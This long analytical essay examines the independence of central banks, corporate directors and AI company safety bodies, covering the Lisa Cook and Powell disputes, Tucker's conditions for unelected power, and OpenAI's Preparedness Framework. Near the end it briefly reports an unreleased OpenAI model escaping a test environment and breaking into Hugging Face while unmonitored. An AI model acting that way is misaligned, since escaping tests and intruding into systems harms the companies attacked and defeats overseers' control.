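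The members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, his choice to lead the federal agency on workplace discrimination; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. They are to recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Cook. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026) reported that the two sides asked the trial judge on 6 November to pause the lawsuit. The administration then moved the hearing to 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

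Cook has refused to attend the White House hearing. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) quotes her lawyer calling the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision". In reply to earlier objections, the administration said the committee might hold her absence against her. Her refusal also carries a legal risk, since she won in June on the ground that nobody had given her a chance to respond.

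The Court required a hearing but not an impartial one. A president can meet the requirement with a panel of his own appointees, so the hearing may do little more than delay a dismissal and force him to state his evidence. The main protection comes afterwards, when a judge decides whether the evidence amounts to cause. The most important question for Cook is therefore what counts as cause, which the June ruling did not define.

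### Jerome Powell and his successor

The rule that governors can be removed only for cause does not protect them from prosecution, and a criminal charge could give a president cause to remove them. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas and threatened to indict him over his testimony about the renovation of the Fed's buildings. He said publicly that he was being threatened because the Fed had set interest rates based on the evidence rather than the president's wishes. Until then he had mostly ignored Trump's attacks. Kohn admired both his long silence and his decision to speak out, which rallied support.

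Some of that support came from Trump's own party. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate committee that considers Fed appointments, said he would oppose any nominee until the legal matter was resolved. The Justice Department later closed the investigation. In September the Fed's inspector general found that the Fed had mismanaged the renovation but committed no crimes (ABC News, *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement*, 2026). Two days later the attorney general, Todd Blanche, confirmed that the department would not reopen the case (Brown, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*, 2026).

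By then Powell's four-year term as chair had ended, in May, and Trump's nominee, Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, had taken over. Trump had written in December 2025 that nobody who disagreed with him would ever get the job. He thus got a chair of his own choosing through the ordinary power of appointment, after a year of threats had failed to get him one. The appointment did not guarantee him the policy he wanted, because Warsh has only one vote and appointees don't always act as presidents expect, as Truman found after choosing Martin in 1951.

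The pressure had no obvious effect on interest rates while Trump was threatening to dismiss Powell. The Fed cut its main rate three times between September and December 2025, to a range of 3.5% to 3.75%, as the job market weakened. Trump had called for a rate of about 1%. The pressure may have made some members more willing to cut, but the transcripts that might offer evidence of this will not be published until the 2030s.

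### What the law leaves to norms

Kohn says independence depends on two other norms besides the one against dismissing people over policy. US presidents should appoint qualified people who will use their own judgement, and the system should respect differences of view among the Reserve Bank presidents. American law requires neither, so a president may nominate a loyalist, and if the Senate confirms the nominee, nobody can challenge the appointment in court.

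The history of removal supports the view that the law alone is not enough. When Trump tried to fire a Federal Reserve governor in 2025, the legal wording on removal had been in force since 1935. Johnson and Nixon governed under the same wording, but neither tried to fire a governor. Something other than the statute held them back, probably the expectation that Congress, investors and their own advisers would object.

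Kohn finds the response in Congress troubling. Many Republicans who believe in an independent Fed have been reluctant to confront the president. Democrats have often defended the Fed's independence, but they have historically cared more about jobs and have sometimes been uneasy when the Fed put inflation first. Kohn still thinks broad support in Congress for the Fed's control of interest rates has largely held, partly because Powell spent so much time talking to legislators.

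Kohn advises central bankers to stick to their assigned goals, explain themselves and be good at their jobs, since he considers competence the best defence of independence. Independence exists so that officials can make unpopular decisions, but officials who need public support to keep it may avoid those decisions. Kohn answers with the example of Paul Volcker, who chaired the Fed during the recessions of the early 1980s. Volcker kept interest rates high and met the people they were hurting, in often uncomfortable meetings. This answer depends on having a chair like Volcker and a president willing to tolerate one.

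Legal protection has mattered more since the norm against dismissal broke down. Without the court orders, Cook would have lost her seat in August 2025, regardless of what former officials and investors thought. But the orders protected her because she was willing to sue the president and spend more than a year under accusation. Truman did not have to dismiss McCabe in 1951, because McCabe resigned. If a governor resigns today, the president can fill the vacancy, and no court will examine why the governor left.

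## When unelected experts may be given power

The rules that stop a president from dismissing a central banker over policy also stop voters from doing so. People who dislike a government's taxes can elect a different government, but if they dislike the central bank's interest rates, an election may change nothing for years. Those rates affect who has a job and who can afford a house. In *The institutional form of independent central banks*, a speech he gave as governor of the Bank of England, Bailey (2026) asked why an unelected institution should have so much authority.

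### The democratic objection

The usual case for central bank independence may also justify taking many other decisions away from politicians. Economists don't want politicians to set interest rates because elections reward short-term gains, but elections do that in nearly every area of policy. Lastra quotes a 1993 article by Gerald Holtham, who saw much more international evidence that governments manipulate taxes and spending for elections than that they manipulate monetary policy. Yet Holtham observed that nobody proposed giving the budget to independent officials. If voters can judge a tax cut made just before an election, it is hard to see why they can't judge an interest-rate cut.

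The political theorist Leah Downey objects on principle to leaving monetary policy to insulated experts. Her book *Our Money* starts from the state's power to create money, which voters first delegate to a government and which is then delegated twice more (Crocker, 2025). According to the publisher's summary in Just Money's *Current Scholarship*, Downey wants the legislature to keep deciding who can create money and on what terms. She thinks that insulating monetary policy has made people distrust both experts and elected politicians.

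Pino (2025) replies in *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?* that there is a reason every developed country has made monetary policy more independent. But part of the reason could be that independence suits governments, which can blame the central bank for unpopular decisions.

The objection has also reached party politics. In autumn 2025 Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, questioned central bank independence itself and suggested he might replace Bailey if he became prime minister, according to The Spectator's *An independent Bank of England isn't working* (2025).

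### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker accepts much of this in *Unelected Power* (2018). He is a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, but he thinks unelected officials hold too much power. He explains the danger in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* (The Regulatory Review, 2018). In a democracy, people can despise the government and still support the system, because they can vote the government out. They can't vote out unelected officials, so when those officials fail badly, people may turn against the system itself.

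Tucker doesn't think expertise justifies independence, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. Britain did roughly this between 1992 and 1997, when the chancellor set interest rates after hearing from the Bank's governor. Investors still expected inflation well above the government's aim, so good advice evidently did not convince them that the government would achieve it.

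The better justification is the commitment problem. Officials who don't face elections, and whose reputations depend on meeting a public goal, have more reason to stick to it. But Tucker sees commitment problems throughout government. If they were enough to justify independence, legislators could give almost everything to bodies like the Federal Reserve, an idea Blinder had raised two decades earlier. Tucker therefore adds other conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from the book. He argues that a legislature should insulate an agency from elected politicians only if all seven hold and only after wide public debate.

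One condition is that "the goal can be specified". This excludes agencies that must balance several vague aims. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, must protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, and help companies raise money, with no ranking among these aims. In 2018 Tucker noted that the Trump administration had appointed a chair who planned to shift the emphasis towards raising money. A mandate that allows this lets whoever appoints the officials choose the policy.

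Society's preferences must also be "reasonably stable and concern a major social cost". Hardly anyone campaigns for high and volatile inflation or for more financial crises. Tucker says environmental policy fails this test in the United States because the public is too divided over it. The test applies to the policy's purpose, so Farage's doubts about independence don't by themselves show that the British public has changed its mind about inflation.

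Unelected experts may be given power only where it is hard to commit credibly to a settled policy; a need for skill alone is not enough. Their policy instruments must be "confidently expected to work", which rules out experiments. There must also be a community of experts outside the agency, because otherwise nobody could tell whether its officials were incompetent or just unlucky.

Tucker answers Holtham with the condition that the agency must not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that materially shift political power. The purpose of a tax law is to decide who pays how much, whereas a committee with an inflation target isn't supposed to choose between borrowers and savers. Its decisions still affect the two groups differently, and the Bundesbank's choice in 1991 to reduce inflation slowly affected who lost a job. The condition therefore depends heavily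 on what counts as "big", which Tucker leaves to public debate because he thinks only politics can settle what counts as political.

The legislature must be able to oversee both how well the agency does its job and whether the arrangement is working, which rules out work too secret or obscure for legislators to follow. Finally, society must be able to reward officials with esteem or prestige that helps keep them committed to the goal. No law can create that esteem, and the desire for it can also lead officials away from the goal. A bank regulator who values bankers' good opinion may drift towards the outlook that Summers called cognitive capture.

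Tucker also sets out how to delegate. Many of his rules resemble the protections central banks already have, such as long, staggered terms and committees in which each member has one vote. Others limit the agency. If it has more than one goal, legislators should rank them. The agency should not bring criminal prosecutions or impose ruinous fines, and it should publish the principles that will guide its discretion. In an emergency, it should try to consult elected representatives before it uses legal powers in ways they never imagined.

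### Interest rates

Setting interest rates meets these conditions most easily, particularly in Britain, where the government publishes a numerical target and ranks employment and growth below it. The Fed's mandate fits less well because Congress did not rank its goals. Money and Banking points this out but still calls the argument for an independent Fed compelling.

Summers doubted even this case in a 2017 exchange with Tucker. He thought the main problem had become too little inflation, so the old argument about the temptation to inflate had lost its force. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to keep interest rates low after 2008, because many savers vote, and that nobody would have trusted them not to inflate away the public debt. The inflation of 2021 to 2023 was stronger evidence against Summers's point about too little inflation than Tucker's reply was. Summers also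 argued that monetary policy had moved closer to budget policy and to deciding who gets credit, and that argument has held up better.

Tucker's second argument for independence comes from the separation of powers, the division of government among bodies that can check one another. Surprise inflation works like a tax on people who hold money or government bonds. In a democracy the legislature has to approve taxes, but a president or prime minister who controlled the creation of money could raise revenue without that approval. This is a good reason to keep monetary policy away from the executive, but it doesn't answer Downey's case for giving more power to the legislature. Tucker acknowledges that a committee of Congress could in principle run monetary policy, and he has to rely on the commitment problem to argue against that.

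### Asset purchases

When interest rates are close to zero, a central bank can try to stimulate the economy through quantitative easing (QE). It creates new money, in the form of deposits that commercial banks hold with it, and uses it to buy mostly government bonds. These purchases raise bond prices and so lower long-term interest rates. The Bank of England bought £895 billion of bonds, and at its height the programme equalled about 40% of Britain's annual output. The Bank still held £524.9 billion of government bonds on 29 April (Bank of England, 2026).

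The purchases put public money at risk. Suppose the Bank buys a bond for £100 that pays £1 a year. If Bank Rate is 0.1%, the Bank pays 10p a year in interest on the £100 it created and makes 90p. If Bank Rate is 4%, it loses £3 a year. It can sell the bond, but higher interest rates will have reduced the price. The Treasury has promised to cover such losses. AJ Bell's *Bank of England’s Bailey defends bond-selling policy against critics* reports that the Bank has been selling its bonds for less than it paid.

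Richard Tice, Reform UK's deputy leader, says this has cost taxpayers a fortune. Bailey, Lombardelli and Ramsden (2026) replied in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that the purchases and later sales had, on balance, lowered the government's borrowing costs by £50 billion to £125 billion. They thought these savings would probably offset much or all of the Treasury's payments to the Bank.

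Even if Bailey and his deputies are right, their estimate supports the democratic objection in one respect, because it means a committee appointed to control inflation changed the government's borrowing costs by tens of billions of pounds. QE also raises the price of assets that richer households own. These look like large choices about distribution, even if the committee didn't intend them to be. Economists are also less sure about the effectiveness of QE than about that of interest rates. Lastra credits the first British purchases in 2009 with restoring bank lending but notes that experts have questioned later rounds.

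One difficulty is that central banks buy bonds both to calm markets and to stimulate the economy. At the start of the pandemic in 2020, frightened firms drew on their credit lines and hoarded the cash. Bailey thinks central banks would have risked a major financial crisis if they had not supplied more money, but he leaves open how long the purchases should have lasted. Wilkins, in *Central bank independence*, would therefore treat the two kinds of purchase separately. She would keep those meant to calm a market targeted and temporary, and require those meant to stimulate the economy to have their own justification as monetary policy. Tucker would keep all such operations as small as their purpose allows. If a central bank buys private companies' bonds, he wants it to buy from as many industries as possible and to choose by formula, so that officials don't favor particular companies.

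In Britain an elected minister has a formal role, because the chancellor and the Bank agree on a limit on the Bank's holdings. In the spring of 2026, however, the governor simply proposed reducing that limit from £555 billion to the amount the Bank still held. The arrangement makes the risk public, but the committee still decides how much to buy or sell.

### Bank supervision

Bank supervisors check whether individual banks are sound and can order them to change. Many central banks took on this work, or more of it, after 2008. In *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision* (2024), Skinner gives five reasons why the independence of the Fed's monetary policy should not extend to its supervision.

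Supervisors can coerce banks by fining them, ordering them to stop an activity or barring bankers from the industry. They must keep banks "safe and sound", which the law doesn't define, and outsiders can't see how they reach their judgements. Many of their standards come from international committees that meet largely out of sight and take no instructions from Congress. One official, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, sets the agenda, whereas twelve people vote on interest rates. Skinner also finds that supervision has followed the president's priorities, with lighter rules under Trump and attention to climate risk under Joe Biden.

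Skinner concludes that supervision is executive power and needs political checks. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the FTC two years later in *Slaughter*. In 2010, Bernanke, then chair of the Fed, had also cautioned against assuming that its independence in monetary policy extended without qualification to overseeing banks.

Skinner's evidence about presidents could also support the opposite conclusion. If supervision changes with each administration, banks can expect strict rules to loosen after an election. Governments want a stable financial system but may lower standards to get more lending and growth, and the damage may take years to appear. This is a commitment problem much like the one with inflation.

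Bank supervision meets Tucker's commitment condition but lacks a specified goal and adequate oversight. Supervisors keep the health of individual banks secret, partly because a bad report could start a run. Legislators therefore can't judge supervisors' work until a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and proposes that politicians decide how severe a shock the financial system should be able to survive.

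Tucker's remedy suits general rules, such as how much capital banks must have, because a legislature can debate those in public. It helps less with decisions about a particular bank, which remain confidential. But Skinner's case for political control is weakest for those decisions, because a minister who could overrule them could also protect a donor's bank. Requiring more than one decision maker and a later outside review would provide oversight without giving ministers that power.

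In *Central bank independence*, a speech at Columbia University in April 2026, Bailey said that independence is harder to define for financial stability. He argued that no single number captures the goal, and that success means no crisis happens. The decisions affect particular firms, which lobby against them, and lobbying grows as memories of the last crisis fade. When Bailey once quoted the economist Hyman Minsky's warning that people come to believe a new era has arrived, a listener politely suggested that it was time to retire Minsky. Financial rules also overlap with legislation, so central bankers have to work closely with the governments they are supposed to be independent of.

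Bailey considers independence in this area "not robust enough" and proposes to base both price stability and financial stability on the value of money. Price stability preserves what a pound will buy, and financial stability ensures that a pound in one bank is worth the same as a pound in another. This gives the two jobs a common purpose but not a useful measure of success. In 2006 a pound in any British bank was still worth a pound, although the banks would soon need rescuing. Bailey himself asks whether financial stability is only about money.

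### Climate policy

Climate policy is easier to judge if we separate measuring risk from trying to change the economy. A flood can stop a borrower from repaying a mortgage, so asking banks to measure that danger is an ordinary part of a supervisor's job. A central bank that buys the bonds of low-emission companies to help them grow is choosing which industries should get cheap credit. Lastra and Skinner draw a similar line, warning against such "green QE" but seeing benefits in measuring climate risk.

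The Bank of England adjusted its purchases of corporate bonds to take account of climate. It could cite instructions from an elected government, because the chancellor regularly writes to the Bank about the economic policies it should support. These letters make the policy more democratic but can make the Bank's mandate less clear. George Osborne, a former chancellor, warned against letting ministers fill them with all their favoured causes. The more goals the letters list, the more easily the Bank can excuse a failure on one by citing another.

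### Accountability without orders

Officials who take no orders can still be required to explain their decisions. If British inflation is more than one percentage point away from its target, the governor of the Bank of England and the chancellor must exchange public letters. They did so again in September 2026 (Bank of England, *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation*, 2026). Since November 2025, the minutes of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee have included a paragraph on each member's views (Bailey, *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, 2025). Readers can therefore compare what each member expected with what happened.

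Legislators can also ask questions that officials would not have chosen to answer. For example, people need to know who made a decision to hold officials to account for it, and in December 2025 the Treasury Committee asked who was responsible for the Bank's bond sales. Bailey and colleagues answered a month later that the rate-setting committee decides how much to reduce the holdings, while the Bank's executives decide which bonds to sell and when.

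Outside evaluation helps when a central bank and its usual critics share the same mistaken ideas. The new minutes followed a review that the Bank had commissioned from Bernanke. A House of Lords committee, which the Bank did not choose, held an inquiry in 2023 and identified groupthink among central bankers and economists generally. Wilkins wants central banks to commit to external reviews, publish the lessons and change their methods accordingly.

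The final element is a mandate that elected representatives can change. Officials answer to the legislature for how they use their power, and legislators answer to voters for delegating it. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, stresses that politicians who think an agency is failing should have to object publicly and explicitly. A private call like Nixon's to Burns is not enough. By this standard the ECB is less accountable than the Bank of England, since changing the ECB's treaty mandate requires every member state's agreement.

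Letters and hearings come after a decision and can't restore jobs lost to a mistake. They also depend on legislators who want to do the work. Tucker thinks members of Congress have strong incentives to delegate without setting clear goals. Without such goals, legislators have little to test an official's explanation against.

In short form, Tucker's conditions for insulating a body from elected politicians are:

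1. Legislators can specify the goal.
2. The public's views on the aim are fairly settled, and the problem it addresses is very costly to society.
3. Elected politicians would struggle to make a believable commitment to a settled policy.
4. Experts confidently expect the instruments to work, and some of those experts are outside the body.
5. The body will not have to make big choices about distribution or values, or materially shift political power.
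6. The legislature can oversee both the body's performance and the arrangement itself.
7. Society can offer officials esteem that helps bind them to the goal.

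## Independence inside companies

Tucker's conditions apply to public bodies that a legislature insulates from politicians. Companies have long had their own form of independence in directors who are not employed by the company and do no significant business with it. These directors address a different problem than independent central banks do, and they mostly protect shareholders.

### What an independent director is for

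Thousands of people may own shares in a large company, and few of them have time to watch its executives, so the executives can serve themselves in ways that harm the owners. Suppose a chief executive owns a warehouse and wants the company to rent it at twice the market price. Neither he nor anyone whose salary depends on him should make that decision for the company. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and allows only independent directors on their audit, nomination and executive pay committees, as Diamond notes in *Impasse in Corporate Law Reform*. A director usually fails the test of independence if she recently worked for the company, does substantial business with it or has a close relative among its executives.

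Directors' independence from managers does little for the public. Suppose an AI company could earn more by releasing a model three months early, at some risk that criminals will use it to break into hospital computers. Managers and shareholders gain, while the hospitals bear the risk. A director with no ties to the managers has no special reason to object, because in an ordinary company her duty of loyalty is to the company and its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation she must also weigh the hospitals' interests, but her independence from the chief executive doesn't make her likely to give them much weight.

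Even shareholders may get less protection than the rules suggest. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman argued in *Reinventing the Outside Director* (1991) that outside directors were much more independent of shareholders than of managers. Shareholders formally elect directors, but usually from candidates the company has nominated. The legal scholar Victor Brudney observed that independent directors rarely got their seats "without at least the prior approval of management". A director who wanted to stay on the board had more reason to please the chief executive than to please scattered shareholders.

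Gilson and Kraakman wanted large investors, such as pension funds, to support a corps of professional directors. A fund that owns shares in every large company gains little by moving money from badly run companies to well-run ones, but it gains if all of them are better run. The new directors would have time for the work and no social ties to managers, and would answer to shareholders. Conti-Brown (2020), in *Independence and Institutional Design*, judges that the idea never took hold and that directors are as busy and as close to managers as ever. Professional directors would not have helped the hospitals, because directors who depend more on shareholders have less freedom to give up profit.

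### Expertise, neutrality and self-restraint

Gilson and Kraakman asked whom a director should be independent from. Conti-Brown, who studies the Federal Reserve, also asks what the independence is for. He compares central banks with company boards and finds three broad purposes, which can overlap.

The first is expertise. Governments leave interest rates to central bankers partly because the work is technical. Gilson and Kraakman hoped that professional directors would similarly be experts in governance. Conti-Brown doubts that such expertise is very useful to a company without detailed knowledge of its business, which is held mostly by insiders.

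Personal neutrality means that the person deciding has no stake in the result. This is why a company asks an outside director to approve the warehouse lease, and why the Fed bars officials from trading individual shares. The person deciding must be independent of whatever creates the actual conflict. Conti-Brown gives the example of a chief executive's golfing partner, who may pass every legal test of independence and still be unable to judge the chief executive's deal on its merits.

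Partisan neutrality, as Conti-Brown calls it, includes cases where people set up an independent institution to protect themselves from their own later decisions, much as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The time-inconsistency argument for central banks is of this kind. The law professor Lynn Stout argued similarly that shareholders hand control of companies to directors partly to restrain themselves. Skilled employees, for instance, may be more willing to spend years on a project if shareholders can't easily cancel it and take out the cash.

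Conti-Brown warns of "independence accretion", in which people create an institution for one of these purposes and then expect it to serve others that its design can't support. More expertise, for example, can reduce neutrality. Brookings' *The case for professional corporate boards* proposes that independent directors sit on no more than two public companies' boards, instead of four or five, to give them more time for each. It describes the head of a Canadian company's audit committee who began visiting the offices a few days a month and soon made sure that every financial issue reached the committee. Those visits made him better informed, but a director who spends that much time with managers may find it harder to vote against them.

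Central banks have the same difficulty when experts disagree. Conti-Brown thinks choosing between the experts' views takes values and judgement, which independence does not supply. Outsiders may be similarly confused about AI companies if they expect a few independent directors to understand the models, judge the chief executive fairly and restrain the shareholders. A professor who owns no shares in the company has some personal neutrality, but may know little about the models and have no power over the shareholders.

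### Whether independent boards make a difference

Independent directors held about 20% of board seats at large American public companies in 1950 and about 75% in 2005, according to Gordon's *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (2006). The definition of independence also became stricter. Gordon found no convincing explanation for the change in the available evidence, which does not clearly show that independent directors make companies more profitable.

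*The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), Bhagat and Black's study of more than 900 large American companies, found that companies with more independent boards did no better than others. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but their results did not improve afterwards. Independence seems to matter more for particular decisions. In a 1988 study of 367 companies, Weisbach found that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely than other boards to replace a chief executive after poor results. Both findings can be true, because a board rarely faces that decision and a new chief executive doesn't always do better.

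Gordon argues that independent directors became more common because, over these decades, American companies came to put shareholders' returns first and share prices came to reflect more information about how companies were doing. Independent directors could then judge managers by the share price, without much inside knowledge or attachment to the managers' plans. Gordon thinks the main effect of adding these directors was to commit companies to raising shareholders' wealth. If he is right, adding ordinary independent directors to an AI company could make it pursue profit harder.

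Gordon also suggests that independent directors help companies to disclose accurate information and obey the law, because legal standards can influence them more readily than they can influence insiders. That would benefit the public but not protect it reliably. In September 2016 regulators fined Wells Fargo, an American bank, because its staff had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. Its lead independent director was Stephen Sanger, a former head of the food company General Mills who had also sat on the boards of Target and Pfizer. The misconduct went on for years despite a distinguished outsider in that role, though one scandal can't show how often such directors prevent misconduct.

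In *The Independence Illusion* (May 2026), Stanford law student Jack Resnick argues that the problem goes deeper than bad rules, because directors belong to a social world of mutual friends and sponsors and so cannot be truly independent of the people they monitor. He cites the payments company Block, whose board approved a $300 million purchase of Tidal, a struggling music service owned by a friend of Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey. A Delaware court called the purchase "by all accounts, a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit, because friendship alone does not disqualify a director under Delaware law.

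Resnick's other cases partly undermine the claim. Delaware's highest court has treated co-ownership of a private aeroplane as a sign that a friendship was too close for a director to be independent. It took the same view of a fifty-year friendship that involved financial dependence. Judges therefore do recognise some social ties, though it is hard to predict which. Resnick shows that a director can pass the legal test and still defer to a friend, but not that directors usually do.

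He is sympathetic to the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li's proposal to let AI systems serve as independent directors, since they have no friends to protect. But someone would still have to choose and configure the system, and if managers did it, they would regain the influence they have over human directors. An AI company would also have to choose between its own product and a competitor's.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Director Independence Reconceived* (2024) argues that the law pays too much attention to directors' ties and too little to their perspective. Directors should ask what managers may have missed as well as whether managers are acting in their own interest, because an executive with no improper motive can still be wrong about how dangerous a product is.

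### Dividing power within a company

Separation of powers is another way to restrain managers, and companies have a rough version of it. The directors approve the main plans, the chief executive carries them out, and auditors, independent committees and courts review parts of the result. Lenders can also act as a check. Alces (2011) notes that their contracts often let them veto some decisions when a company is in poor financial condition, and that they influence managers by threatening to declare a default. That threat works because the company needs the money, whereas a safety committee usually has nothing comparable to withhold.

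The comparison with a government fails because all authority in an ordinary company comes from the shareholders, whereas an American president and Congress win separate elections and neither can simply replace the other. Shareholders of most Delaware companies can dismiss directors without giving a reason. They can't amend the company's charter on their own, because the board has to propose the change before they vote on it, but they can first elect a board that will. Each step normally takes a majority of the voting shares, while an amendment to the American constitution needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. At a company like Meta, one person has enough votes to elect the board and approve a charter amendment.

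Company law offers something like a central bank's staggered terms. If a company elects a third of its directors each year, shareholders need two annual elections to replace a majority. Delaware law then lets them dismiss a director early only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. Delay helps protect low inflation because a government gains less from inflation that people expect. It protects a cautious board less well, because shareholders who wait two elections to replace the board can still profit from the product it held back, unless competitors have taken the market.

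A company can make its directors harder for investors to replace by letting someone other than the shareholders choose them, as Anthropic does with its trust. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has the sole power to appoint the directors of the company beneath it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring. But directors chosen this way still depend on the company's staff for most of what they know about its models.

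### Caputo's proposal

In a 2024 proposal, Caputo argued that a company needs independence both on its board and among the staff who test for danger. His example was OpenAI, whose Preparedness Team tested new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The team reported to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company. The group decided whether to send a case to OpenAI's leaders and the board, and could recommend precautions.

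Caputo found that the chief executive controlled this whole channel. The chief executive appointed the advisory group's members and chair, and only had to consult the board. Membership rotated every year, which left little time to gain experience, and no rule protected anyone from dismissal. If the Preparedness Team saw a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it relied on his appointees to tell it when it needed to step in.

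Caputo suggested three protections modelled on those of independent agencies. The board would have to ratify appointments. Members of the team and the group would be protected from removal, and a reserved fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. They would also report directly to the board. Staff could then bring the board bad news with less fear for their jobs.

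Caputo admits this would slow decisions and use money that could go towards useful products. He notes that American law had been turning against independent agencies because they obstruct the executive. The ruling in *Slaughter* has since removed the protection of the Federal Trade Commission, which he had named as a model alongside the Fed. But that ruling concerns the president's constitutional powers and doesn't stop a company from protecting its own staff. Caputo thinks the case for independence is stronger in a company in one respect, because a president is at least supposed to serve the public, whereas an AI company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good.

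His other caveats are more serious. He thinks outside regulation would still be necessary, and that democratic government protects the public better than a company's own rules. He also doubts that internal institutions are enough, given that Altman returned to OpenAI within days of his dismissal in 2023. Almost half of the company's AI safety researchers had left since the board changed.

Caputo also doesn't discuss a legal difference between the Fed and private companies. Court orders kept Lisa Cook in her seat at the Fed while she fought her dismissal. An American company that breaks an employment contract usually has to pay damages, but courts seldom make it take the employee back. An AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford the damages for dismissing a safety official. To make dismissal difficult, the company would have to require the board's consent as well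 as promise compensation.

### What OpenAI's rules say

Six months after Caputo's article, OpenAI published revised rules for the advisory group in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new rules contain none of his three protections.

| | Federal Reserve governor | Caputo's proposal | OpenAI's advisory group, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President nominates, Senate confirms | Board must ratify | Chief executive or his delegate appoints |
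| Term | 14 years | Not specified | One year, renewable |
| Dismissal | Only for cause | Protection against removal | No protection stated |
| Money | The Fed's own income | Reserved fund | Chief executive or his delegate decides |
| Power | One vote on interest rates | Advice, with direct access to the board | Advice only |

The rules on membership no longer mention consulting the board. The chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision on releasing a model and on accepting any remaining risk, and can decide without the group's participation. The document states that the group cannot "filibuster". It doesn't name the group's members, who are OpenAI staff according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025).

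The rules give others ways to find out what the group thinks. OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. These powers partly answer Caputo, since the committee doesn't have to wait for the group to raise a concern, though it still has to know what to ask for.

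The committee has become more independent of management. Altman, the chief executive, was once a member and so helped review his own decisions. He had left by September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The OpenAI Foundation says Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's centre for AI standards, joined later. Kolter testified in a lawsuit that the committee had used its authority to delay releases, which is better evidence of a working check than anything in the advisory group's rules.

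Protecting safety staff from removal might not stop a company from reorganising their team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness Team. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders of its work on cyber, biological and other risks all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team*, neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job, so a rule against dismissal would have made no difference. Congress would have to change the law to split up the Federal Reserve Board in this way, but OpenAI's framework has no comparable barrier to reorganisation.

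Independence also can't make up for a mistaken view of the danger. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. Safety staff with secure jobs would have helped only if they had recognized what the model could do and had the power to insist on monitoring.

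Monitoring is also expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new system requires about 20% more computing power and is compulsory in the later training of its most capable models. A reserved fund that covered only salaries would leave the chief executive in control of computing power, which is a much larger cost. For Caputo's third protection to work, the company would have to reserve computing power too.

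The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger until the company has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model to reach that level, in its ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework. At the end of September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Under the 2025 rules, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but the chief executive or his delegate decides on them. Altman can therefore decide whether his safety advisers become harder to dismiss, unless the board steps in.

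## Whether the argument carries over to AI companies

A company will make its safety advisers hard to dismiss, or let outsiders choose its directors, only if it gains something by limiting its own power. A government with an inflation problem does gain from such limits. Whether an AI company does too depends first on how much it benefits when people believe its promises.

### What a believed promise is worth

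A hypothetical company promises not to release a model it judges too risky. If people believe the promise, careful engineers join, hospitals sign contracts and legislators see less need for new laws. In this example, that trust is worth 10 to the company and releasing the model is worth 8. People decide whether to trust the company before the model is ready, much as workers agree on wages before they know what inflation will be.

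| | Trust is worth 10 | Trust is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the company keeps it | 10 | 5 |
| People believe the promise and the company breaks it | 18 | 13 |
| Nobody believes the promise and the company releases the model | 8 | 8 |

When trust is worth 10, the company gets 10 by keeping its promise not to release the model, but 18 by gaining trust and then releasing it. Anyone who can work this out won't believe the promise, so the company ends up with 8. It could get 10 by handing the decision to trustees who would refuse to release the model. This is the time inconsistency problem in Barro and Gordon's model of inflation, and the company should want to delegate for its own sake.

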